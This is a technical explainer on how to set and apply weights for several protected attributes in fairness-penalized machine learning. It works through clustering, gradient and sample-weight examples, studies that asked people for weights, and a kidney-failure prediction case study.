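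Later studies have improved on FairKM without fully answering this question. Lee, Jeong and colleagues compared it with newer methods in 2026, and their own method usually achieved smaller gaps for a similar loss of cluster quality. But their comparison uses the largest gap among intersectional groups, which does not show the gap for each attribute.

Xi and Yu do report separate results for the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents in the crime data. The disparities before correction were 0.201, 0.274 and 0.002. One version of their method reduced the first two to 0.022 and left the third unchanged because it was already close to zero. The model then explained 49% of the variation in crime rates, down from 64%. Their method uses sample weights instead of a fairness penalty, so it is only loosely comparable to FairKM, but in both cases fairness improved least for the attribute with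 the smallest initial disparity.

### Attributes that overlap

Even on a common scale, weights do not match influence when attributes overlap. In the census data, for example, relationship status records whether someone is a husband, a wife or a child in the household, so it largely repeats marital status. Family status in effect gets two of the five equal weights, and the two attributes together make up over half of the estimated starting penalty.

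Researchers who study composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score, have measured this problem. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, define a component's influence by how much of the variation in the final score it accounts for. They examined the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its designers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. But the components are strongly correlated, and reporting practices had an influence of 0.30, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the others. To get the intended influence, the designers would have needed to give safeguards a weight of −0.46, so a country with better safeguards would get a lower score.

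Weights are easier to correct when components overlap little. In an index of how well land retains water, five equally weighted components had influences from 0.10 to 0.31. Becker and colleagues equalized these influences by using weights between 0.10 and 0.29. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) analyzed five composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and concluded that stated weights hardly ever match actual effects.

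An employer that penalizes gaps on both race and national origin can check for overlap by training several models with different settings. If the two gaps rise and fall together across those models, their weights in effect add up. The employer should then split one weight between the two attributes, unless it has a reason to count the overlap twice.

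## Putting the weights into the loss and the update rule

Once the gaps share a scale, each attribute weight becomes a multiplier in the loss. Each training step calculates how a small change to the model would change the loss, and an update rule uses the result to modify the model slightly. Doubling the weight on sex doubles the sex gap's contribution to that calculation, but it rarely halves the gap. The effect on the gap depends on the shape of the penalty, on what the same change does to the other gaps, and on whether training moves people between clusters, adjusts a model's parameters or reweights the examples.

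### Moving one person between clusters

FairKM, the clustering method of Abraham and colleagues, builds on k-means, which puts similar records together by minimizing the squared distance between each record and the average of its cluster. With attribute weights, the loss is

total loss = clustering loss + λ × Σ over clusters [ (n / N)² × Σ over attributes (wₐ × Dₐ) ]

where n is the number of people in the cluster and N the number in the dataset. Dₐ is the squared difference between a value's share of the cluster and its share of the dataset, averaged over the values of attribute a.

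The formula is easier to follow in numbers of people than in shares. A cluster's surplus of women, e, is the number of women it has beyond what a proportional cluster of the same size would have. In a dataset that is half women, a cluster of 10 with 7 women has a surplus of 2. Multiplying the squared difference in shares by (n / N)² gives e² / N², so the penalty adds up squared surpluses.

Now let one person leave the cluster, and let q be the share of women in the dataset. If a woman leaves, the cluster has one woman fewer, but its proportional number of women also falls by q, so the surplus falls by 1 − q. If a man leaves, the surplus rises by q. The squared surplus therefore changes as follows:

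- a woman leaves: (1 − q)² − 2e(1 − q)
- a man leaves: q² + 2eq

The cluster that the person joins changes in the same way with the signs of the 2e terms reversed. Adding the changes for both clusters, averaging over the attribute's values and dividing by N² gives δₐ, the change in that attribute's part of the penalty. With two clusters, FairKM moves the person if

change in clustering loss + λ × Σ (wₐ × δₐ) < 0

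The weight multiplies the change a move would cause. Suppose twenty people, half of them women and half of them older, are split into two clusters of ten. Cluster 1 has 7 women and 3 older people, and the method considers moving an older woman to cluster 2.

| | Surplus in cluster 1, before and after | Squared surpluses of both clusters, before and after | Change in penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|
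| Women | 2 → 1.5 | 8 → 4.5 | −3.5/400 |
| Older people | −2 → −2.5 | 8 → 12.5 | +4.5/400 |

Leaving cluster quality aside, the method rejects this move when the weights are equal, because the penalty would rise by 1/400. It accepts the move if the weight on sex is more than 9/7 (about 1.29) times the weight on age. After the move, cluster 1 has 6 women among its 9 people, which is closer to half, but only 2 older people.

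The 9/7 figure holds only for these surpluses. If cluster 1 had started with 8 women and 4 older people, the same move would change the terms by −5.5/400 and +2.5/400, and the algorithm would accept it under equal weights. Because of the squaring, any fixed pair of weights favors different attributes at different points in the run.

Cluster quality can still block a move. Abraham and colleagues recommend setting λ to the square of the average cluster size, so λ is 100 here. With a weight of 2 on sex and 1 on age, moving the older woman lowers the weighted penalty by 2.5/400, or 0.625 after multiplying by λ. The method accepts the move unless it raises the sum of squared distances by more than 0.625.

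Weights matter only when a move improves the balance of one attribute and worsens that of another. Cluster 1 must contain at least four younger women, and moving any of them to the other cluster improves the balance of both sex and age, whatever the weights are. Four such moves leave clusters of 6 and 14 people, each exactly half women and half older people. FairKM considers people one after another, so a larger weight on sex may change whether the older woman is moved early on without changing the final clusters much.

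Abraham and colleagues expected a larger weight to improve balance on its attribute, which is plausible but untested, since their experiments varied only λ. On the physics problems, raising λ from 1,000 to 10,000 gradually reduced the imbalances, with a small loss of cluster quality. The closest they came to testing unequal weights was in runs that penalized one attribute and ignored the other four. On the census data, those runs usually balanced the chosen attribute better than runs on all five, except for race. These runs don't show whether a ratio of 2 to 1 makes a noticeable difference.

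The break-even ratio also depends on the formula. Jiang and colleagues add up absolute differences in shares without multiplying them by cluster size. On that measure, moving the older woman would improve the score once the weight on sex reached 13/12 (about 1.08) times the weight on age. Their method never moves a single person, because it builds clusters by splitting the data with rules such as "more than five years of experience". The weights help determine which rule it picks at each split. The method cannot revise an early split, so a weight that leads to a poor first rule affects every cluster below it.

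### How the pull changes as a gap closes

Most predictive models train by gradient descent. The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss, one for each of the model's parameters, and each step moves the parameters a little way downhill. Write g for the signed gap, for example the average score of suitable men minus that of suitable women, and φ(g) for the penalty on it. By the chain rule, the update is

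new parameters = old parameters − η × [ slope of prediction loss + λ × Σ (wₐ × φ′(gₐ) × slope of gₐ) ]

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps, and φ′ is the slope of the penalty. The attribute weight always multiplies φ′, so its effect depends on how φ′ behaves as the gap closes.

| Penalty | φ(g) | φ′(g) | What happens to the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | g² | 2g | Fades in proportion to the gap |
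| Absolute | g without its sign | +1 or −1 | Stays constant, then reverses at zero |
| Signed | g | 1 | Stays constant and continues past zero |

In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number, t. Raising t from zero reduces a sex gap of 0.20 by t and adds t² to the prediction loss. With λ = 1, setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives t = 0.20w / (1 + w) for the squared penalty and t = w / 2 for the other two, though t does not rise above 0.20 under the absolute penalty.

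| Weight on sex | Final gap, squared | Final gap, absolute | Final gap, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.300 |

A squared penalty doesn't completely close the gap at any finite weight, and each increase in the weight narrows it less than the one before. An absolute penalty closes it completely at a weight of 0.4, and further increases change nothing. A signed penalty reverses the gap, so men end up behind.

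Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, used both absolute and squared penalties. They introduced the squared version because the absolute one has no defined slope at zero. They weighted the gaps in false positives and false negatives separately, but tried only equal weights or a weight of zero on one gap. In one illustration, group membership predicted the outcome with 10% error and a neutral feature with 20%. As they raised both weights from 0 to 300 to 600, the model came to rely entirely on the neutral feature. The weights are this large because the prediction loss is a sum over thousands of examples. If it were an average, the equivalent weights would be thousands of times smaller.

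Because an absolute penalty has no slope at zero, it pulls a gap near zero one way and then the other by a full step, and a larger weight makes these swings larger. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) avoids this by replacing the absolute gap with √(g² + ε²), where ε is a small constant, so that the pull fades smoothly as the gap nears zero. Its training method, SAFER, also subtracts a threshold equal to the gap that chance alone could explain. The pull is nearly constant well above the threshold, falls to half that strength at the threshold, and drops to less than 1% when the gap is 0.05 below it.

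Raising a weight has little effect when the penalty's gradient is close to zero. When the researchers tested this penalty on the COMPAS data on reoffending, the average gap beyond what chance could explain stayed near 0.06 however far they raised λ above 5. After they added a small term without a threshold, the gap fell to 0.018 at λ = 100. But the threshold is useful where gaps are mostly noise. On a small German credit dataset, removing it raised the prediction loss at λ = 20 from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same loss as a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5.

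SAFER also had a lower prediction loss than a squared penalty at comparable fairness on census income data (0.383 against 0.411). This is weak evidence about the shape of the penalty, because the two methods also computed the gap differently.

### Two attributes that pull against each other

A change that closes one gap often widens another. Suppose that raising t still closes the sex gap of 0.20, but also widens an age gap of 0.05 by half as much. With squared penalties the loss is

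loss = t² + w_sex × (0.20 − t)² + w_age × (0.05 + 0.5t)²

Its slope is 2t − 2w_sex(0.20 − t) + w_age(0.05 + 0.5t). Setting this to zero gives

t = (0.4 w_sex − 0.05 w_age) / (2 + 2 w_sex + 0.5 w_age)

| Weight on sex | Weight on age | t | Sex gap | Age gap | Prediction loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.052 | 0.124 | 0.022 |
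| 1 | 4 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.115 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.013 |

Weights of 4 on sex and 1 on age cut the sex gap by about three-quarters but make the age gap two and a half times as large as with no penalty. Even a weight of 4 on age doesn't bring the age gap below its starting value, because the sex gap still has the larger effect on the update at the start. The two effects cancel when the weight on age is exactly 8 times the weight on sex, and the model then doesn't change.

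Multiplying all the weights by the same factor has the same effect as multiplying λ by that factor, so weights of 4 and 4 are equivalent to weights of 1 and 1 with λ four times as large. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 4 and 1 therefore both prioritizes sex and raises the total weight from 2 to 5. With the same ratio and a total of 2, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the sex gap falls to 0.085, compared with 0.052 at weights of 4 and 1. To measure the effect of the priority alone, a designer has to compare weights with the same total.

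Even a very large λ doesn't remove both gaps. With equal weights, t approaches 0.14, which leaves a sex gap of 0.06 and an age gap of 0.12. The ratio of the weights determines where the model ends up as λ grows, and λ determines how close it gets to that point. Part of this difference is hard to see in the example because the model has only one number to adjust. Weights of 4 and 4 give nearly the same result as 1.6 and 0.4, which would be unlikely in a model with thousands of parameters, where one change might reduce both gaps and another only the age gap.

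With absolute penalties, the same conflict gives all-or-nothing results. Weights of 1 and 1 would close the sex gap and leave an age gap of 0.15. Weights of 1 and 4 would close the age gap and widen the sex gap to 0.30. Squared penalties are therefore preferable for a compromise between attributes, though absolute penalties are worth considering when the goal is to close one gap.

Large weights can also make training diverge. With weights of 4 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes t from 0 to 0.155 and the second to 0.147, which is close to the minimum. With weights of 40 and 10, the first two steps take t to 1.55 and then to −10.4, and the values keep growing. A smaller learning rate fixes this, because the loss still has a minimum. A designer who doesn't realize this may conclude that the fairness goal is unattainable.

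The rate of one half in this example is invented, but such conflicts do occur. *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to detect smiles in photographs. Reducing the gender gap by 0.189 raised the age gap by 0.033, about a sixth as much.

### What the weights do to one applicant's score

The slope of a gap combines pushes on individual scores. Suppose 1,100 applicants are suitable: 600 men and 500 women, with 700 younger and 400 older. Suitable women score 0.10 below suitable men on average, and suitable older applicants score 0.05 below younger ones. Under a squared penalty, each woman's score is pushed up by 2 × 0.10 / 500 and each man's is pushed down by 2 × 0.10 / 600, both multiplied by the weight on sex. The pushes for age follow the same formula, and each person's total push is the sum of the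 two.

| Suitable applicant | Push with equal weights of 1 | Push with age doubled to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older woman | +6.5 | +9.0 |
| Younger woman | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Older man | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| Younger man | −4.8 | −6.2 |

(The pushes are in ten-thousandths.) Doubling the weight on age reverses the direction of the push for older men. They gain as older applicants if the employer sets the weight on age above 1.33 times the weight on sex, and lose as men if the employer sets it lower.

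Everyone in a row gets the same upward or downward push on their score. Buyl and colleagues observe this in penalties built directly on gaps, which carry little information about whose score should change most. Training then converts these pushes into parameter changes. In logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, this step multiplies each push by p(1 − p), where p is the person's current score. That factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at 0.95, so the penalty has most effect on people with middling scores.

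People with middling scores are the right ones to affect only if the threshold is also in the middle of the scale, and even then the average score can be misleading. If all men score 0.51 and all women 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 selects every man and no woman, yet the gap in scores is only 0.02. If men score 0.95 and women 0.60, the same threshold selects everyone, but the gap is 0.35. A weight on the gap would have a much stronger effect in the second case. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that no rescaling of average scores can fix this. SAFER passes each score through a steep S-shaped curve centered on the threshold, which concentrates the weight's effect on people whose outcome could change. Without that curve, the prediction loss on the census income data was about 0.14 higher at the same level of fairness.

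A model can also shrink the gap between groups without treating them more equally. Halving everyone's score halves the gap in average scores on every attribute, and the larger the weights, the more this lowers the penalty. Buyl and colleagues guard against this by dividing each group's rate by the overall rate, so that scaling all scores down leaves the penalty unchanged.

The effective weight also depends on the batches. Each training step usually uses a small random batch of examples, and the penalty can compare only the groups in that batch. In a batch of 64 applicants, a group that makes up 2% of the data is missing 27% of the time, and in those steps the penalty does not cover that group. The penalty in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds up squared differences between every pair of groups in the batch. An attribute with seven groups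 can contribute 21 pairs and an attribute with two groups only one, so the penalty's terms would need normalizing before anyone weighted the attributes.

### Turning group weights into sample weights

The method by which Nakamoto and colleagues turn group weights into sample weights can also change people's labels. Their loss adds, for each group, a term

v × n × (true positive rate of the reference group − true positive rate of the group)

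where v is the group weight and n the size of the group. The difference keeps its sign. With the invented figures from the first section, men are the reference group with 600 suitable members, and the 1,181 women include 500 suitable ones.

The conversion takes three steps.

1. Replace cross-entropy with a simple cost of 1 for each wrong decision.
2. Work out what selecting or rejecting each applicant costs once the penalty is included. Selecting one more suitable woman raises the women's true positive rate by 1/500, so it earns a reward of v × 1,181/500. Selecting one more suitable man costs v × 1,181/600. The penalty does not involve unsuitable applicants.
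3. Give each applicant a sample weight equal to the difference between the two costs, and label them with the cheaper decision.

Rejecting a suitable applicant adds a loss of 1, so a suitable woman gets a sample weight of 1 + 2.36v and keeps the label "select". For a suitable man, the loss from rejecting him minus the loss from selecting him is 1 − 1.97v. While this difference is positive, he keeps his label but gets a lower weight. Once v exceeds 0.51, the difference is negative, so rejecting him gives the lower loss and his label changes to "reject".

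| Group weight v | Sample weight, suitable woman | Sample weight, suitable man | His label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.80 | Select |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 0.02 | Select |
| 1 | 3.36 | 0.97 | Reject |
| 10 | 24.6 | 18.7 | Reject |

Nakamoto and colleagues use the changed labels in their text, but the algorithm in their appendix passes the original labels to the classifier. Someone who followed that algorithm with v = 1 would give suitable men a weight of 0.97 and the label "select", which is almost the same as applying no penalty to them.

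The same group weight v also has different effects in different datasets, because the reward for selecting a suitable member is v divided by the share of the group that is suitable. In the hiring example 42% of women are suitable, but in the kidney data only about 7% of Black patients went on to kidney failure, so a group weight of 0.1 would raise such a patient's sample weight to 2.5. The effects of several group weights add up, since every penalized group lowers the sample weights of white reference patients whose kidneys failed. Given the group sizes in that study, three equal group weights would start to change those patients' labels when each reached 0.15.

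In the first step, Nakamoto and colleagues say that the simple cost has the same solution as cross-entropy, which is true of decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but not of scores. If 30% of the people with some profile are suitable, cross-entropy leads to a score of 0.3 and the simple cost to a score of 0. Both scores mean rejection at a threshold of 0.5, but only the score of 0 does at 0.15, the threshold in the kidney study.

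The conversion also changes who gets the most help. Gradient descent on the original penalty pushes a suitable woman's score p in proportion to p(1 − p), whereas her extra sample weight pushes it in proportion to 1 − p. At a score of 0.05, the second push is 20 times as strong. Sample weights therefore do more for suitable people whom the model badly underrates. This is arguably an advantage, but it means the two methods will not give the same model for the same v. Nakamoto and colleagues judge each trained model by its decisions, so they don't rely on the conversion being exact.

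### Why large signed penalties overshoot

The sample weights explain why extremely large group weights lead to a score of 0 for everyone in the reference group and 1 for everyone else. Suitable men now have the same "reject" label as unsuitable men, so the training data contain no examples of men to select. Suitable women have enormous sample weights, while unsuitable women still have a weight of 1. Unless the model can perfectly distinguish suitable from unsuitable women, it does best by selecting all women. At v = 100, a woman would get a score of 0.96 even if only one in ten women with her profile were suitable.

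A model that isn't given an applicant's sex cannot follow this rule exactly, so it relies on features that correlate with sex. When v is very large, only suitable women labelled "select" and suitable men labelled "reject" still matter, so the hiring model learns to predict sex. If 6% of suitable women and 2% of suitable men have a certain profile, that profile's score approaches 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75, regardless of how well people with that profile do the job.

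Signed penalties have a second defect when there are several groups. A group that has overtaken the reference group contributes a negative amount, which can cancel the positive amount from a group that is still behind, so the total may be small even though neither gap is zero. Nakamoto and colleagues choose among trained models using a score that treats overshoot as zero unfairness. This prevents one group from offsetting another, but the score then penalizes overshoot only through the loss of accuracy.

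They also derive a version for error rates. Every woman gets a sample weight of 1 + v, and every man gets 1 − v × 1,181/1,390. Above v = 1.18, men's weights are negative, so all their labels switch and training rewards the model for being wrong about them. For outcomes with no upper limit, such as predicted medical costs, a signed penalty on average errors keeps pushing the groups' predictions apart as the weight grows.

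A squared or absolute penalty can counter overshoot because its gradient changes sign when the gap does. However, an unpenalized gap can still overshoot. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) describes models trained under a tightening limit on the difference in selection rates between men and women, then tested on inputs altered by an attacker. In the logistic regression model, women's true positive rate went from 17.3 percentage points below men's to 3.0 points above. In a small neural network, it went from 8.7 points below to 8.7 above. A designer who cares about true positive rates should therefore penalize the gap in those rates.

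### Weights that change during training

An older alternative is to adjust the weights automatically during training. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) starts with weights that reflect group size and updates them after every batch. For each group, it computes F, the overall error rate minus the group's error rate, which is negative for a disadvantaged group. It then adds η × F to the group's running total, called a multiplier, and calculates the group weights from these multipliers.

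Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 30% and 10%. The overall rate is 20%, so F is −0.10 for the first group and +0.10 for the second. At the rate of 0.01 that Maheshwari and Perrot recommend, the first group's weight rises from 0.500 to 0.501 and the second's falls to 0.499. If the gap stayed the same, the weights would reach 0.6 and 0.4 after 100 steps. The adjustment stops when the gap closes and reverses if the other group falls behind. Unlike a squared penalty, it doesn't fade too early as the gap shrinks, and unlike a fixed signed penalty, it doesn't overshoot, apart from temporary swings.

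After 500 steps without improvement, the second group's weight would reach zero and then become negative, so mistakes about that group would lower the loss. Maheshwari and Perrot allow negative weights deliberately and prove that equal error rates sometimes require them. If even the most accurate possible model for older applicants makes more errors about them than about younger applicants, the only way to equalize the error rates is to make more errors about younger applicants. They link this to "leveling down" and suggest tolerating a small remaining gap.

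In a test on photographs of faces with race as the protected attribute, the method reduced the average difference in prediction rates from 0.045 to 0.011, but accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%. Across all the datasets tested, no method was consistently best on both fairness and accuracy.

Weights that change during training also give a designer less control over which attribute counts for more. If training can close both the sex gap and the age gap, the multipliers keep changing until both are closed, and a higher update rate for age only closes the age gap sooner. To make age count for more in the finished model, the designer would have to set a limit instead of a weight, allowing a larger remaining gap on sex.

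## Choosing the numbers

The employer's weight for age, whether 0.2 or 0.6, has to come from a designer's judgement, from the people the model affects, or from an automatic search, because no update rule can determine what it should be.

### The designer's judgement

Designers often set weights without noticing. According to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), many AI experts check a single protected attribute such as gender, or add race and age to meet legal standards, and then apply the same fairness measure to all of them. Some reuse a measure from an earlier project. These habits produce the equal and zero weights discussed at the start.

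A designer can choose the weights by swing weighting, the method described earlier in which people compare specific reductions in each gap. This is quick and the designer can explain the result, but equally careful designers will disagree. One who relies on the hiring experiments would put age first, and one who reasons from American history would put race first. People's jobs also affect what they want. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024), which proposes deriving weights from discussion, gives the example of a hiring agency and an expert on discrimination. The agency might care most about treating individuals consistently, to protect its reputation, while the expert might care most about differences between groups.

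The employer can at least find out how much its own people disagree by having several of them set weights separately before they discuss the question. The range of weights they choose is worth testing later.

### Which attributes people put first

Luo and colleagues asked people without AI training to do the expert's job. They recruited 30 participants, most of them under 40, through social media and university channels. Each spent nearly two hours with a model that rated German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which of the applicants' 20 features the model should not discriminate on and ranked them. They then picked a fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap for each chosen feature. The analysis covers 26 participants because the other four cared about which inputs the model used, not its outcomes.

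| Feature | Chose it (of 26) | Ranked it in their top three |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | 18 |
| Foreign worker | 21 | 11 |
| Age | 20 | 13 |
| Has given a telephone number | 15 | 8 |
| Number of dependents | 12 | 4 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | 8 |

People only partly agreed on which attributes to protect. Eight ranked something other than gender, age or foreign-worker status first, and five left gender out. More than half wanted protection for applicants without a telephone number, which no discrimination law provides, and some of them said that having a number has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

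These rankings don't determine the weights. Someone who ranks gender above age and age above foreign-worker status could mean 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, or 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The rankings were also unstable. Ten of the 26 participants changed their order after choosing their measures and hearing that measures can conflict, mostly by moving one feature within the top three.

None of the 26 people chose the selection-rate gap, which New York City's audit rule uses. The most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires the model's output for a person to stay the same if only the feature in question changes. Twenty people used different measures for different features. An employer that did the same would lose the common scale needed to weight attributes.

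*Whose Preferences?* (2024) also found that people are stricter about gender. Annotators judged pairs of sentences that differed in the gender, race or religion they mentioned. The odds that they would accept different treatment of the two sentences were about a third lower for gender than for race. Their personal opinions hardly differed between religion and race.

Public opinion ranks the attributes in nearly the reverse order of the hiring experiments, where older applicants faced a large penalty and women on average faced none. The two conflict less than they seem to, because most participants in the credit study explained their choices by saying that a feature is irrelevant to repaying a loan or that people cannot help having it. They were not estimating how much discrimination occurs. An employer can ask the public which differences in treatment would be wrong, but it needs other evidence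 to learn which are common.

### Asking people for weights

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let people set weights directly. Eighteen participants wrote 47 fairness criteria of their own for the same kind of credit model. When they combined several measures into one criterion, they could give each measure a weight between 0 and 1, but nobody did. All eight combined criteria joined the measures with "AND", so a model had to satisfy every one. Thirteen participants set priorities among their criteria, also without using weights. Eight of them required a certain number of criteria to pass, and five required only the most important ones to pass.

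Eighteen people with an average age of 31 cannot represent the public, but their choices suggest that many people think of fairness as a set of requirements and have no fixed rate in mind for trading off one gap against another. Their reasons also show why it matters who takes part. Six considered historical bias, as Abraham and colleagues recommend, but five started from their own disadvantages. One of these five was an immigrant who wanted nationality to be protected after being turned down because of it. A panel with no disabled members could easily overlook disability.

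Researchers can instead infer weights from choices between models. Suppose that a manager at the employer prefers a model with a race gap of 4 points and an age gap of 8 to one with a race gap of 8 and an age gap of 4. If the manager adds up weighted gaps, race must have the larger weight. If the manager would switch to the second model were the first model's age gap 12 points, the weight on race must also be less than twice the weight on age. The weight on race is then between one and two times the weight on age, and each further question narrows that range.

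Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this with ten people and two kinds of error in cancer diagnosis. Everyone knew which error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. The researchers inferred from their choices that correctly identifying a cancer counted between 1.8 and 31 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient, depending on the person. Most people were fairly consistent, and the inferred weights predicted at least 87% of 15 further choices for nine of the ten. The highest ratios are imprecise because the procedure stops once it has narrowed the smaller weight to a range about 0.03 wide, so a ratio of 31 could be anything from 20 to 63.

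Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, had already worked out a version for squared gaps between groups. It is meant for practitioners who want to weight each gap differently but cannot supply the numbers. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) uses the same kind of question to recover how much weight errors carry, the fairness violation and the trade-off between the two. This comes closest to what a designer of attribute weights needs. However, Hiranandani and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, whose answers follow a hidden formula, and the people in the two credit studies may not have such a formula.

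### When people disagree

A single set of weights can hide disagreement within a group. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, recruited 85 people online to rate how fairly a US tool for kidney offers treated older, female and Black patients. They used the ratings to estimate how much weight the participants as a whole gave to each of three fairness measures. The first compares the tool's predictions between patient groups, and the other two also account for the surgeon's decision. The weights were 0.14, 0.44 and 0.42 for race, and 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40 for gender.

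The researchers also simulated a population in which a third of the people favored each measure. The estimated weights changed from one run to the next because no set of weights clearly fit best. Fairly even weights, such as those for gender, are therefore weak evidence that people share a view.

The group's ratings implied that the tool was completely unfair by age and completely fair by gender and race. Telukunta and colleagues respond that the age differences are clinically justified, and they advise the tool's operator to explain this to the public. They may be right, but an organization that consults people should decide beforehand whether the answers can change the model or only how it is explained to the public.

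*EARN Fairness* (2024) sets out a process in which people state their own preferences and then negotiate a joint decision. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) treats agreement on fairness definitions as essential before development continues. Agreement is worth seeking, but the employer should keep a record of the individual answers, because an average can match nobody's view. For example, if half the panel wants weights of 0.8 on race and 0.2 on age, and the other half wants the reverse, the average is 0.5 on each.

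### Automatic search

As described above, Nakamoto and colleagues convert group weights into sample weights in a paper they posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They choose the group weights with a four-step computer search.

1. Draw a random weight for each group, using the same range for all groups.
2. Train a model with these weights on two-thirds of the data and score it on the remaining third. Do this three times, so that each third serves once as the test.
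3. Repeat with new weights, for example 40 times.
4. Keep the weights with the best average score and train the final model on all the data.

The score combines unfairness and accuracy. Written so that lower is better, it is

score = α × (unfairness / unfairness without a penalty) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost / (accuracy without a penalty − 0.5))

Nakamoto and colleagues call α the "fairness score weight", which makes it a fifth kind of weight. It ranges from 0, where only accuracy counts, to 1, where only unfairness counts. The values in between are harder to interpret. If the model without a penalty is 95% accurate, then at α = 0.5 removing a tenth of the unfairness makes up for a loss of 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. At α = 0.1, it makes up for a loss of half a point.

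Unfairness here means how far each group's true positive rate falls below the reference group's. The researchers combined these shortfalls in three ways. Population-weighted scoring averages them over people, equally weighted scoring averages them over groups, and worst-group scoring uses only the largest.

### The simulations

Nakamoto and colleagues first tested the search on artificial data. Each dataset had a million people and three overlapping groups that are disadvantaged by a model without a penalty. In the first setting, the groups made up 32%, 20% and 37% of the population. In the second, the first group shrank to 1%. In the third, each group made up 2% to 3%. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, with ten values of α from 0.1 to 0.99.

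As α rose, the group weights found by the search grew larger on average, and they differed between groups and settings. At α = 0.5, the average shortfall in the first setting fell by 8 percentage points and accuracy fell by 3. In the third setting, where the groups were small, both fell by 7, so the shortfall fell much less for each point of accuracy lost.

The three scoring rules gave similar accuracy and similar average shortfalls. They differed mainly in the largest remaining shortfall, which was smallest under worst-group scoring and largest under population-weighted scoring. The comparison method, which sets limits on unfairness and comes with Fairlearn, never beat the new method on both accuracy and average unfairness, but it was faster, taking 9 minutes rather than 46.

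The results of both methods varied more from run to run when groups were small. Even the smallest simulated group had about 10,000 members, far more than some groups in real data.

### The kidney study

The test on real data used US primary care records of patients aged 35 or older with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The model used data from 2017 and 2018 to predict whose kidneys would fail in 2019, and it flagged anyone with an estimated risk of 15% or more. Race and ethnicity were used in the penalty but not as inputs to the model. White patients were the reference group. Nakamoto and colleagues left Native American and Pacific Islander patients out of the penalty because there were too few of them.

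The revised version covers 67,901 patients. Without a penalty, the true positive rate was lower than the reference group's by 0.06 for Black patients, 0.15 for Asian patients and 0.08 for Hispanic non-white patients. One set of weights removed the gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients but left a gap of 0.10 for Asian patients, who make up about 2% of the sample. Worst-group scoring cut the gap for Asian patients to between 0.02 and 0.04. But it lowered sensitivity, the true positive rate across all patients, so the model missed more people whose kidneys later failed.

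Nakamoto and colleagues label the first of these results inconsistently. In the revised text they attribute it to equally weighted scoring, but in the results table they list it under population-weighted scoring. This conflict doesn't arise in the December version, where both rules selected the same weights at α = 0.1. Anyone reusing the revised result should ask which rule produced it.

The December version covers 67,397 patients. Its 30 combinations of scoring rule and α led to only six sets of weights.

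| Scoring rule and α | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Black gap | Asian gap | Hispanic non-white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Population-weighted, 0.1–0.2; equally weighted, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Equally weighted, 0.2–0.3 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Population-weighted, 0.3 and above; equally weighted, 0.4 and above | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
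| Worst-group, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Worst-group, 0.2–0.6 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Worst-group, 0.7 and above | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The second row improves on the first because two gaps close with almost no loss. The last row is much less attractive because worst-group scoring closed the Asian gap but nearly doubled the Hispanic non-white gap.

Raising α should make the search prioritize the largest gap more, yet in the last two rows that gap rose from 0.11 to 0.13 while accuracy fell. The weights must have ranked differently during the search than in the final results. This is probably chance, since an appendix lists only 104 Asian patients whose kidneys failed. If a model identifies a quarter of them, the standard error of that rate is about 4 percentage points. The fall in the Asian gap from 0.15 to 0.10 in the revised version is a difference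 of about five patients.

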